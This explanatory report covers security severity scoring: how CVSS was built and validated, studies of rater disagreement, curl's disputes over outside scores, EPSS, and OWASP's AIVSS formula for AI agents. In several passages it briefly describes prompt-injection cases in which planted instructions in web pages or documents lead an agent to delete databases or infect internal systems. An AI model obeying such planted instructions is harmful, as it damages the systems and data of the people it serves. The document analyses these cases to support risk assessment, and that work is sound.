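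The constants in the CVSS formula are fitted values, like those in a statistical model. In 2014 and 2015, members of FIRST's CVSS group described a set of real flaws with the metrics and labelled each one Low, MedLow, MedHigh, High or Critical. The group then hired mathematicians to find a formula whose scores would fall in the right ranges. There were only four ranges, so a MedLow flaw could score as Low or Medium, and a MedHigh flaw as Medium or High. The mathematicians still couldn't find a formula that fitted every label, and FIRST declared an "acceptable deviation" of 0.5 points. The fitting may explain some of the formula's odder features, such as a term raised to the 15th power when scope is changed. FIRST did not publish enough data for anyone to repeat the fitting.

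### How closely the formula matched its maintainers

Mell and colleagues tested whether the formula at least does what its makers wanted. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also runs the NVD, published their study in November 2022 as NIST IR 8409. Spring, who had led the SEI critiques, was the second author.

A vector is the full list of metric values that describe a flaw, and version 3.1 allows 2,592 different vectors. The researchers used the 66 most common, which covered 90% of the 73,446 flaws that the NVD had scored under version 3.1 by January 2021. Twelve members of the CVSS group compared these vectors in pairs, marking one as much less severe than the other, less severe, equal, more severe or much more severe. A program used their answers to sort the vectors and choose the next comparison, so nobody had to judge all 2,145 pairs. The researchers told the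 experts to give their own opinions rather than go by the existing scores, and to disregard any particular installation. The task took 3.5 hours on average, though one person finished in about 40 minutes.

On average, two experts gave conflicting verdicts on 22.5% of pairs and disagreed about which flaw was worse on 14.4%. One expert had ranked everything backwards, which the researchers corrected after checking. The fastest expert repeated the task and contradicted their first attempt on 27.9% of pairs.

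To combine the rankings, the researchers treated each expert's answer about a pair of flaws as a vote. Opposing votes cancelled out and counted towards a tie. If four experts thought flaw X was worse, four thought flaw Y was worse and two called them equal, the result was "equal". The combined ranking had 16 levels.

A ranking gives an order but not a score for each level, so many sets of scores would fit it. The researchers looked for a set that fitted the ranking and stayed as close as possible to the actual CVSS scores. Minimising the average gap brought it to 0.13 points, and minimising the largest gap brought it to 0.40. All but one of the 66 vectors were in the right severity band. The exception had a CVSS score of 6.8 (Medium), but based on the ranking, it should have scored about 7.2 (High). Its CVSS score was 0.2 points below the High band, well within FIRST's tolerance of 0.5.

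This is good evidence that the formula puts common flaws in nearly the order its maintainers would. It doesn't show that they would have given any flaw a 9.8, because the researchers took the numbers for the comparison from CVSS itself. The close match is also with a pooled opinion, and pooling turned much of the disagreement into ties, so an organisation that relied on one analyst's judgement could get quite a different order.

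All 12 experts were co-authors of the study and maintainers of the system, and they knew its scores well. They were a sensible choice for testing whether the formula captures the maintainers' view, but people who defend hospitals or power stations might rank the same flaws differently. The study also did not test the other 2,430 vectors with non-zero scores. Those vectors are rare among ordinary software flaws, but AI agents might produce them more often.

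A formula's agreement with experts doesn't show that its scores are right, because if the experts overestimate the damage from some kind of flaw, the formula will too. When NIST (2022) published a draft of the study in June, it asked readers to suggest data that could provide ground truth. Records of which flaws attackers exploited are one candidate, though they measure the likelihood of an attack rather than its severity.

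Mell and colleagues concede that arithmetic on ordinal values is "invalid in most cases" and defend the formula only as a black box for ranking flaws. On that reading, a security team may fix a flaw scored 9.8 before one scored 8.4, but it has no basis for treating the 1.4-point gap as a measured difference in severity or for averaging the two scores.

### How version 4.0 replaced the formula

For version 4.0, FIRST based the scores on the experts' ranking instead of fitting a formula to a sample of their labels. New metrics had raised the number of possible base vectors from 2,592 to 104,976, and the threat and environmental metrics brought the total to about 15 million. That was too many for any group of volunteers to compare, so FIRST used five properties to sort the vectors into 270 sets of roughly equal severity.

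| Property | Levels | Most severe level |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector, privileges required and user interaction | 3 | Anyone on the network, with no account and no help from a user |
| Attack complexity and attack requirements | 2 | No defences to evade and no special conditions |
| Impact on the vulnerable system, and how much the organisation depends on it | 5 | Total loss of confidentiality and integrity on an important system |
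| Impact on other systems | 3 | Danger to human safety |
| Exploit maturity | 3 | Reported attacks or ready-made attack tools |

Multiplying the levels gives 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 sets. Experts then compared the sets, and FIRST ranked them from these judgments using Elo, the chess rating method. Each comparison counted as a game won by the set the experts judged more severe.

Next, FIRST divided the ranking into Low, Medium, High and Critical. Five of the group's 30 or more members marked the three boundaries, and FIRST averaged their answers. It kept the score ranges from version 3, so Critical still starts at 9.0. There were more sets than available scores, so within each band a clustering algorithm gave the same score to sets with similar Elo points. Finally, FIRST added small adjustments so that changing any one metric would, where possible, move the score by at least 0.1.

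To score a flaw, a calculator finds its level on each of the five properties and looks up the score for that set. It then counts how many steps the flaw lies below the set's most severe vectors and subtracts a fraction of the gap to the next set's lower score.

The flaw that scored 9.8 under version 3.1 is at the most severe level on every property except impact on other systems. If the attacker needs local access, the flaw drops one level on the first property and moves to a different set. For other flaws, the attack vector can matter much less. FIRST gives the example of a flaw in the MySQL database software that scores 5.1 and requires the attacker to have an ordinary account. An organisation that runs the database on a secure internal network can change the attack vector from network to adjacent, but this lowers the score only to 4.9. The drop is small because the account requirement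 already puts the flaw at the middle level of the first property, and the change leaves it there.

Scores from CVSS versions 3.1 and 4.0 aren't interchangeable. A local flaw that requires an ordinary account and gives complete control scores 7.8 under the version 3.1 formula and 8.5 in FIRST's guide to version 4.0. A table of AI risk scores would have to state the CVSS version, because a difference between two interfaces might come only from using different versions.

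### Which criticisms the new method answers

The method is much easier to follow than the old formula, which used a 15th power, and FIRST has published the steps and the lookup table. The experts also compared whole combinations of properties, so the trade-offs between unrelated properties no longer come from multiplying arbitrary numbers.

Some of those trade-offs remain, however, because FIRST fixed them when it defined the sets. Three kinds of attack tie as the most severe at the middle level of the first property. One needs an adjacent network, one needs an ordinary account and one needs a user's passive involvement. If they are otherwise identical, they get the same score, as they did under version 3.1. The experts could rank that set against other sets but could not rank the three attacks within it against each other.

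The new method also still does some arithmetic on ordinal values. The final adjustment treats every step from one metric value to the next as equally large. This affects the score far less than multiplication did in the old formula, and FIRST intended the adjustments to be smaller than the uncertainty in the ranking. Averaging the five members' boundaries is harder to defend, because it assumes that places in a ranking are evenly spaced and it helps decide which flaws count as Critical. The guide also omits how many experts compared the sets and how often they disagreed, both of which the NIST study reported for version 3.1.

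The scores still don't measure the amount of harm. A large Elo gap between two sets means experts would nearly always call one of them worse, even if it were only slightly worse. A ranking by experts also doesn't provide the ground truth that was requested. The SEI's own CERT Coordination Center seems comfortable with less precision, since its software for CVSS decision tables implements the version 4.0 severity bands but provides no numerical scores.

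### Where the damage lands

Scope was a yes-or-no switch, and there was only one set of impact values. If an attack slightly damaged a web server and seriously damaged its visitors' computers, the vector could not show which system suffered which damage. A typical cross-site scripting flaw scored 6.1 with scope changed and 5.4 with scope unchanged, so two vendors who read the definition of scope differently would publish different scores for the same flaw.

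Version 4.0 has two sets of impact values, one for the vulnerable system and one for "subsequent systems", meaning any others that the attack harms. In cross-site scripting, the website is the vulnerable system and the visitor's browser is a subsequent one. If an attacker breaks out of a virtual machine and deletes files on the host computer, the attack affects both systems. An organisation can also use the environmental metrics to record that an attack could injure people.

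Separate impact values for the vulnerable system and subsequent systems suit AI agents much better than a single set, because a hijacked agent often does its worst damage in other systems. A prompt injection that exposes the agent's own files would be scored as impact on the vulnerable system, and one that makes the agent wipe a customer database would be scored as impact on a subsequent system. A rater could see from the vector which kind of damage an extra tool had made possible.

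Deciding where the agent ends is difficult. FIRST counts a database that serves only one smart speaker as part of the speaker, and in its user guide it usually treats a web application and its database as one system if they share credentials. FIRST also counts no subsequent impact in some cases where the application already had a legitimate path to the resource. Companies often give an agent such a path by connecting it to email or payroll with valid credentials. One rater might therefore put the payroll system inside the agent's boundary and another outside it. FIRST would need to add an example about agents to settle the question.

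Version 4.0 also has no good place for an attack success rate. FIRST split the old complexity metric into one metric for defences the attacker must evade and another, attack requirements, for conditions the attacker may not control. Attack requirements covers attacks that work only occasionally, but its only values are "none" and "present". A rater who treated hijacking as such an attack would have to enter "present" for both the highest and lowest success rates in Anthropic's July tests, even though they differed about a hundredfold.

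## What happened when people used CVSS scores

Rating interfaces separately is useful only if different raters would reach the same rating and the rating would change a decision. Organisations have scored security flaws with CVSS since 2005, so their experience is a practical test of both conditions.

### How far raters agree

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 current CVSS users. On average they had used it for 6.5 years, and about half rated their expertise in version 3.1 as advanced or expert. Each participant scored four of eight security issues. Six of the eight were flaws that an attacker could exploit directly. The other two were "security deficiencies", weaknesses that make some other attack easier but do no damage by themselves.

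The researchers concentrated on attack vector, user interaction and Scope because experienced raters had told them that these metrics cause arguments. The flaws they chose are therefore probably harder to score than average, but they include familiar types, such as the three at the top of a 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. The last column shows the answer the researchers derived from FIRST's published examples.

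| Flaw | Metric | How raters split | FIRST's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDF opened in Google Chrome | Attack vector | About 70% network, 30% local | Network |
| Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Attack vector | About 60% local, 40% network | Local |
| Banking app that fails to check a server's identity | Attack vector | About 60% network, nearly 30% adjacent network | Network |
| Cross-site scripting through a link the victim clicks | User interaction | 76% required | Required |
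| Cross-site scripting stored on a page the victim visits | User interaction | 58% required | Required |
| Five of the six flaws | Scope | About 60% unchanged, 40% changed | Changed for cross-site scripting, unchanged for the rest |

Raters split between "changed" and "unchanged" on Scope in nearly the same proportions for every flaw, whichever answer was right, so their choices apparently had little to do with the flaw. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Version 4.0 drops Scope. It also divides user interaction into passive and active, which might help with the stored attack, but the survey didn't test that version.

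Raters of AI agents would face a problem similar to the one raised by the two PDF flaws. In both flaws, the attacker hides a malformed image in a PDF, and FIRST's scores differ (8.8 for Chrome, 7.8 for Acrobat) only because of the attack vector. The vector is "network" for Chrome, which receives the file from the network and opens it itself, and "local" for Acrobat, which opens a file that another program has delivered. If an agent read a poisoned web page through a separate search tool, a rater who counted the tool as part of the agent would choose "network", while one who counted it as another program would choose "local".

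Wunder and colleagues left the impact metrics out of their analysis because they depend too much on the particular installation. In written comments, participants complained about missing context 67 times for the three impact metrics and eight times for attack vector. Impact accounted for most of the gap between the chatbot and the hijacked agent in the earlier example, so the metrics that would best distinguish the interfaces are also the hardest for raters to judge from a description.

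The security deficiencies may be the better guide to how people would rate prompt injection, which also exploits a general weakness. Severity ratings varied most for one of these deficiencies, a missing protective setting on a browser cookie. Some participants thought neither deficiency belonged in CVSS. One deliberately entered "physical" as the attack vector to get a Low score that looked right, although this misdescribed the attack.

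Participants with more years of CVSS experience were not measurably more accurate, but those who consulted FIRST's documents when scoring did somewhat better. About 30% of participants had never read those documents, and the median assessment took five minutes. Clearer instructions might therefore improve agreement, but the personal factors studied explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy.

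### Scoring the same flaw twice

Nine months after the main survey, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original issues, mixed in with two they hadn't seen. Of these participants, 68% put at least one original issue in a different severity band from before. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%, calculated from the published counts) landed in a different band, 24 lower and 27 higher. The researchers had again picked difficult cases, so ratings of typical flaws would probably be more consistent.

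Disagreement between raters is easier to fix than inconsistency in one rater. If one analyst always treats a poisoned document as a network attack and another always treats it as local, each produces a stable ranking, and the company can resolve the conflict by choosing a rule or having one person do all the scoring. Neither remedy is enough for an analyst who answers "network" in January and "local" in October, because that analyst's ranking depends partly on when they scored each flaw. The company would then need several people to score independently and compare answers, which costs more. A 60–40 split in a single survey could come from firm but opposing views or from guesswork, and the repeat ratings suggest that guesswork plays a large part.

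Inconsistent scoring would be especially harmful for AI ratings because models and their settings change so often. If an assessor moved a coding agent from High to Medium after an upgrade, a buyer would want to attribute the lower rating to the upgrade. But assessors as inconsistent as these participants would often have changed the rating even without an upgrade.

Even so, at least three quarters of the participants agreed that CVSS is useful, although an overwhelming majority also agreed that scores depend on who calculates them. These opinions are compatible because two teams that fill in the same metrics can see exactly where they disagree, even if they can't agree on a score. "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring," one participant wrote. The approval figure is biased, however, because the survey admitted only people who were still using CVSS.

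### curl, a library in twenty billion installations

The developers of curl stopped using CVSS years ago. curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, explained why in *CVSS is dead to us* (January 2025). He argues that CVSS suits people who know exactly how a product is used and what an attack would do to it. The curl team can't know this for a library that runs on many systems with different build options, and the base score has no field for how few people use the affected feature. Instead, the team discusses each flaw and labels it Low, Medium, High or Critical.

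Publicly known flaws get an identifier in a shared catalogue called CVE, and security scanners look up the CVSS score attached to it. If the developer supplies no score, an outside body may add one. NVD used to do most of this scoring, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has since taken on much of it. Stenberg has disputed several of these outside scores.

| Flaw in curl | The curl team's rating | Outside score |
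|---|---|---|
| Overflow in the retry timer (CVE-2020-19909) | Not a security problem | 9.8 from NVD |
| Memory error in proxy handling (CVE-2022-42915) | Medium | 9.8 from NVD |
| CVE-2024-11053 | Low | 9.1 from CISA, later 3.4 |

The timer bug appeared when someone told curl to wait an extremely long time before retrying a failed transfer. The number overflowed and curl retried too early, according to *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023). The memory error was a real security flaw, but *NVD makes up vulnerability severity levels* (2023) explains that the team kept it at Medium partly because an attacker would have had only a very short time to exploit it. In the CISA case, Stenberg proposed a score of 5.3, and within 90 minutes the agency cut its own score to 3.4 without giving a reason.

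Some readers replied that Stenberg's complaint was with CISA, not CVSS. They have a point about the timer bug, because it's hard to imagine an installation in which 9.8 would be right, and NVD seems to have misjudged it. But better analysts wouldn't solve the separate problem of not knowing how each installation uses the software. A flaw in a rarely used option may be serious for a company that depends on that option, but it is harmless to everyone who leaves it off. Although people who know the code chose the curl team's "Low", it has the same problem because it is also one rating for everybody.

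Stenberg would prefer each user or distributor to score the flaw for their own purposes, which is close to what FIRST already recommends for libraries. A member of the CVSS working group replied that the group was discussing guidance on scores for individual platforms, and accepted that one assessment can hardly suit every platform.

The published score affects users. Stenberg describes some who delete parts of their operating system to stop a scanner's alerts, and others whose contracts give them a fixed number of days to deal with each alert. NIST (2026) announced in April that NVD would no longer routinely add its own score when the submitter of a flaw had already given one, because submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. The change reduces one source of conflicting scores, but it doesn't settle the dispute over curl, whose entries arrive without a score.

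A developer that sells a model through an API has much the same problem as the curl team, because it doesn't control its customers' harnesses or credentials. If it published no score, an insurer or security vendor that knows even less about the product might publish one instead.

The comparison fails once the software is in use. The curl team can't see what users do with the library, and each user has to install a fix. An API developer processes every request, so it could learn more about the systems its product is used in than the curl team can, even if it can't see a customer's whole system. It can also change a safeguard for all its customers at once.

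Disputes over a closed model's rating would be harder to settle, though. Anyone who doubted CISA's 9.1 could read curl's source code and the fix, but outsiders can't inspect a closed model this way, so the outcome would depend on whose tests people trusted. Models with public weights are more like curl, because the developer can't track them after they're downloaded but outsiders can test them freely.

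### Why organisations leave the environmental metrics blank

CVSS's environmental metrics let organisations adjust a score for the setting in which they use the software, but researchers have long thought that few organisations fill them in. *Identifying Relevant Information Cues for Vulnerability Assessment Using CVSS* (2018) describes the base metrics as by far the most used, and *CVSS-BERT* (2021) describes the other metric groups as "rarely used in practice".

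Neither of those papers measured it, but the survey by Wunder and colleagues is less discouraging. In that survey, 55% of participants used at least one of the optional scores at work, and 70% wanted to. But the 55% includes people who used temporal metrics as well as environmental ones, and it counts someone who adjusts one score a month the same as someone who adjusts them all. The participants were also interested enough in CVSS to spend half an hour on an unpaid survey.

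The work needs information that many organisations don't have to hand. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* lists 11 facts about a machine that could change a score, including whether it sits behind a proxy, how the owner has set its privileges and how confidential its data is. According to the guide, a company's equipment database is typically far from complete. In README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*, Mayuresh Dani, a threat research manager at Qualys, says the use of these metrics depends on whether an organisation has the staff to enter the data.

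This work can have little effect on the score. One of FIRST's examples is a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a network device and scores 9.3. If the owner records that a firewall protects the device, the score drops to 8.7. Also recording an intrusion prevention system lowers it to 7.7. If the owner then records that the device runs only some of the time, the score stays at 7.7. The first two entries could well be worth the trouble, since together they take the flaw from Critical to the lower part of High.

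Leaving fields blank also protects the analyst from blame. CVSS treats a missing value as the worst case, so nobody can accuse an analyst who enters nothing of playing down a flaw. An analyst who lowers a score has to justify it, and FIRST suggests that a manager might sign off the change, which would leave a record of who approved the lower score if attackers later broke in. FIRST's guide still recommends filling in the fields, and its contributors report much less patching work as a result. They also suggest applying one correction to a whole section of the network at once to reduce the labour.

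An AI interface score that relied on deployers to describe their own installations would probably have the same problem. Most small firms would keep the developer's default, so the default would in effect become the rating. It would then matter a great deal whether that default assumed an approval prompt before each command.

There are two reasons to expect somewhat better results for AI. First, a firm with one coding agent has to describe only one deployment and its later changes, while a security team has to consider a stream of new flaws (NVD alone added details to nearly 42,000 in 2025). Second, the harness already holds much of the information, so software could read the permission mode, the list of connected tools and the sandbox settings directly and fill in those fields. A person would still have to enter the value of the data, because software couldn't tell how much the firm would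 suffer if the agent deleted a particular database.

### Whether high scores predict attacks

Many security teams use a simple rule, such as fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 or higher. Such a rule can be judged by which flaws attackers later exploit. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) was built to predict this, and it estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. The first version used 16 variables. Later versions use machine learning on more than a thousand, including the vendor's name, public attack code and online discussion of the flaw.

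EPSS's developers use three measures to compare rules for choosing which flaws to fix. Effort is the share of all flaws that a rule selects. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploited. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, from March 2025, applies these measures to about 239,000 flaws and the attacks recorded over the following 30 days.

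| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix flaws with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| Fix flaws above an EPSS version 4 threshold, set for similar coverage | 6% | About the same | 47% |

A team that picked 50.7% of the flaws at random would expect to cover 50.7% of the exploited ones. The CVSS rule covered about one and a half times as many, so high scores predict exploitation, but weakly. The EPSS rule covered about 12 times as many as a random choice of the same size. *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019) had already shown the weakness of the CVSS rule, putting its efficiency at 5–7% and its coverage at 45–65%.

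EPSS's own developers produced these figures, and Empirical Security sells services based on the system. The developers tested only published base scores, which are the scores most people can look up. A team that also filled in the threat metrics would lower the scores of flaws with no known attacks and should get better results. The data also contain only detected attacks. NIST warns in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) that EPSS has "known inaccurate values".

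The same EPSS threshold can also select a different share of flaws after an update. Empirical Security's *EPSS* shows that this happened when the developers added malware activity to the data for version 4. Version 5 followed in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a rise from 0.514 to 0.633 on a measure of how well the system ranks exploited flaws above the others. A random guess scores about 0.025 on this measure, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

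FIRST stresses that the CVSS base score measures severity, not risk, so CVSS's defenders can reply that the EPSS comparison tests the score on predicting exploitation, which it wasn't designed to do. A fair test of severity would compare the damage that high-scoring and low-scoring flaws do once attackers exploit them, but EPSS's data don't record damage. EPSS doesn't measure severity, so a flaw that it rates as almost certain to be exploited may do little harm.

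The reply is a better defense of the standard than of the way people use it. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 59% of participants used CVSS to decide what to fix first and 56% used it in risk assessments. The score they see also includes the default assumption that attackers have a working exploit, although only 3–5% of flaws have known exploits, according to FIRST's implementation guide.

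CVSS scores do change decisions, but teams that follow the 7.0 rule spend most of their effort on flaws that attackers don't use in the following month. People would be likely to misread an interface score in the same way. A firm might ban a coding agent rated 9 that runs in a sealed sandbox, and approve without discussion a chat window rated 3 that advises a million customers a year about their medicines. Printing "severity" beside the number probably wouldn't prevent this misreading, since the same warning hasn't prevented it for CVSS.

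### Outcome data for AI deployments

EPSS's developers could measure all this because they could combine two records. The CVE catalogue gives each flaw a standard name, and security companies' sensors detect attacks on the named flaws. By version 4, they were collecting evidence of exploitation for about 12,000 flaws a month. When outcomes are known, developers can fit a model to find which properties matter, so no committee has to choose the weights.

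Sophos, summarising the research behind EPSS, reports that the properties CVSS records made little difference to whether attackers exploited a flaw, while public attack code and the vendor's identity did matter. Similarly, attackers might mostly target whichever AI agent is most popular or already has a published attack, which a score based on autonomy, tools and memory would not reflect.

The public evidence on AI deployments doesn't yet allow a comparable test. The hijacking and refusal rates in the earlier sections come from experiments in which testers chose the attacks. Collections such as the AI Incident Database list real failures, largely from press reports, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many deployments ran without trouble. Developers may have much better data in their own logs. To test an interface score, they would have to record each deployment's interface,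 permissions and safeguards, along with how much people used it and what went wrong.

Records of incidents involving AI models would also go out of date faster than records of software flaws. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that 38% of current exploitation attempts target flaws published more than ten years ago, so old data on flaws remain useful. Of the flaws that attackers exploit, half are first attacked within 139 days. Anthropic released at least four models in about that time in 2026, so by the time a few months of incidents had been recorded for one model, many customers would often have replaced it.

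Incident data grouped by interface and permissions might stay useful for longer. A category such as "runs code without approval and holds production credentials" can include deployments of many successive models, so its incident rate could still be informative after an upgrade. Models differed widely in the injection tests, which suggests that the rate would need regular correction, but an insurer could at least start from it.

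## How AIVSS adds agent features to a CVSS score

AIVSS takes the CVSS score of a flaw and raises it according to what the affected agent can do. OWASP gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but it could be catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the results to a competitor. A rating for each interface would have to reflect this difference.

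Ken Huang, who chairs the AIVSS project, thinks CVSS can't measure the non-deterministic behavior of agents, according to SANS's *SEC595*. In *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, Huang presented version 0.5 as an initial release and asked for contributions. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on March 19 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) had projected version 1.0 for 2026, but 0.8 still seems to be the latest version in early December.

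### Ten factors and two multipliers

The rater gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. This table condenses the rubric.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone on production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, but only through tightly limited tools | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of a cloud account |
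| Language | Structured inputs only | Plain language for questions and retrieval | Plain language drives planning and tool calls |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as the user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict guardrails | Varies widely, with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Complete logs | Fragmented logs or "black box" reasoning | Nobody can trace why it acted |
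| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching, for instance per tool | Takes on other roles or crosses between customers' accounts |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

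The sum of the ten, *F*, runs from 0 to 10. The rater also chooses a threat multiplier, *T*, which is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 (the default) if working attack code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP justifies the high default by noting that many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language, and that attackers' own agents can turn a published description into a working attack.

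The mitigation factor, *M*, is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. To count as strong, a safeguard has to be validated and consistently enforceable in real operation. With *B* as the flaw's CVSS version 4.0 base score, the formula is:

AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

The term 10 − *B* is the gap between the flaw's score and the maximum. The agent's features add part of that gap to the flaw's score, and the safeguards then scale the total down. The severity bands are the same as in CVSS, with High starting at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0.

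Version 0.5 averaged the two parts instead:

AIVSS = (*B* + *F*)/2 × *T* × *M*

This meant a severe flaw could look mild if the AI system had few agent features. A flaw with a base score of 9.4 in a chatbot with *F* = 2.0 would have scored 5.5. Version 0.8 gives it 9.5 because, before mitigation, agent features can only raise a score.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) still used the old formula in August, after the new one came out, to score attacks on AP2, Google's protocol for payments by AI agents. One attack, which reuses a payment authorisation, had a base score of 8.9. It scored 6.3 where a single agent did the shopping and 6.7 where several agents could reuse the authorisation at once. With the same inputs, the new formula (version 0.8) gives 9.3 and 9.4. The rating would move from Medium to Critical with no change in the attack or the agents, so a published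 AIVSS score is hard to interpret without its version number. The comparison is approximate because the list of factors changed slightly between versions.

### One flaw behind four interfaces

Suppose a logging component behind all four interfaces sometimes drops entries, so someone with an ordinary account can act without leaving a record. OWASP gives a similar logging flaw a base score of 5.3 (Medium), and this example uses that score for every interface. *T* is 0.97, and *M* is 1 because there are no effective safeguards.

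| Factor | Chat | Plain API | Scoped tool use | Autonomous code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tools | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Language | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Context | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
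| Self-modification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ***F*** | **2.0** | **2.0** | **4.5** | **8.0** |
| **AIVSS** | **6.2, Medium** | **6.2, Medium** | **7.4, High** | **8.9, High** |

The chat window gets most of its zeros because it has no tools and takes no actions. It scores 0.5 each for taking questions in plain language, giving answers that vary within the product's guardrails, and remembering the current conversation. Opacity also scores 0.5 on every interface, because the dropped entries leave fragmented logs.

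The API stores nothing between calls, so it gets 0 for Persistence. It gets 1 for Non-determinism because this developer has added none of the instructions that a chat product supplies. This offsets its advantage on Persistence, so chat and the API tie at 2.0. The total alone does not show that the API needs guardrails and that chat handles stored conversations.

The tool-using deployment is a help-desk assistant. It can look up a customer's record and update a ticket by itself, but a person has to approve a refund, so it scores 0.5 for Autonomy and 0.5 for Tools. Language rises to 1 because plain-language requests now lead directly to tool calls. The assistant bases its decisions on one narrow source, the customer's record. It has strict guardrails, remembers the current ticket, and uses a separate limited account for each tool.

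The last deployment is a coding agent that works unattended with production credentials. It gets 1 for Autonomy, Tools and Language. It also gets 1 for Context because it acts on whatever it finds in the code and command output, 1 for Non-determinism because little constrains its choice of commands, and 1 for Self-modification because it writes and runs code. It keeps no memory between sessions, switches accounts only between tools, and passes work to one known helper agent. The gap is 4.7, so the uplift is 4.7 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 3.65, which brings the score to 8.9.

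The order is sensible, and the scores fall into two bands, but some of the individual values are debatable. The API gets 0 for Autonomy because the model itself takes no actions, but a customer's program may act on its output with nobody watching. A developer who assumed that some customers will build coding agents on the API would have to enter the last column's values and publish a score of 8.9 instead of 6.2.

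The coding agent's score is also very close to a severity boundary. If attackers started exploiting the flaw, *T* would rise to 1.00 and the score to 9.1, which is Critical. Another half-point on any factor would raise the score to 9.2.

### Why severe flaws hardly move

If the same four deployments had a flaw with a base score of 9.4, they would score 9.5, 9.5, 9.7 and 9.9. All four would be Critical, and the difference between chat and unattended code execution would shrink from 2.7 points to 0.4.

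The reason is easier to see if *k* stands for *F*/10 × *T*. Before mitigation, the formula is then the same as:

AIVSS = (1 − *k*) × *B* + *k* × 10

The score is a weighted average of the flaw's severity and 10, with *k* as the weight on 10. In the chat window *k* is about 0.19, so the score depends mostly on the flaw's severity. In the coding agent *k* is about 0.78, so every flaw scores near the top of the scale. There, a trivial flaw with a base of 2.0 scores 8.2 and a serious one with a base of 8.0 scores 9.6, which reduces a six-point difference to 1.4.

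The AIVSS formula adds the most to the scores of the mildest flaws. This doesn't match OWASP's description of agent features as a "force multiplier" for technical flaws, since a multiplier would add the most to the worst flaws, just as doubling 4 adds more than doubling 1. The larger increase might be right for some mild flaws, because a minor flaw in an agent with production access can do great damage. But in the database example that motivates the system, a bad flaw becomes much worse, and a score capped at 10 can barely reflect the change.

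The ten worked examples show the same compression.

| Example | CVSS base | *F* | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9, Critical |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7, Critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4, Critical |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0, Critical |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3, Critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9, High |
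| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2, Critical |
| Supply chain risk | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7, Critical |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3, High |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1, High |

Three of these flaws are Critical by base score, three are High, three are Medium and one is Low. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three are High. The AIVSS scores bunch together partly because OWASP picked powerful agents to illustrate its ten core risks. No example has an *F* below 6.5 or any mitigation. A firm with both chatbots and agents would see a wider spread, but it would still have trouble deciding which of its coding agent's flaws to fix first.

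OWASP advises readers to use the bands and treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. This is reasonable advice for anyone who reads too much into a decimal, but it makes the bunching worse, since seven of the ten examples then tie. AIVSS also wouldn't help a firm with a single agent rank its flaws. If *F*, *T* and *M* are the same for every flaw, the AIVSS order matches the CVSS order, with more ties after rounding.

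### Counting one capability more than once

In the tool-misuse example, an attacker plants instructions in an agent that can generate and run code, and the agent infects internal systems. The CVSS vector rates the losses of confidentiality and integrity as high, on the grounds that the agent can execute code. The same ability is counted again when the agent gets 1 for Tools because it has "code generation and execution tools". The agent's connection to internal development systems also counts several times, since it raises the CVSS impact on subsequent systems and gives the agent 1 for Identity and 1 for Multi-agent.

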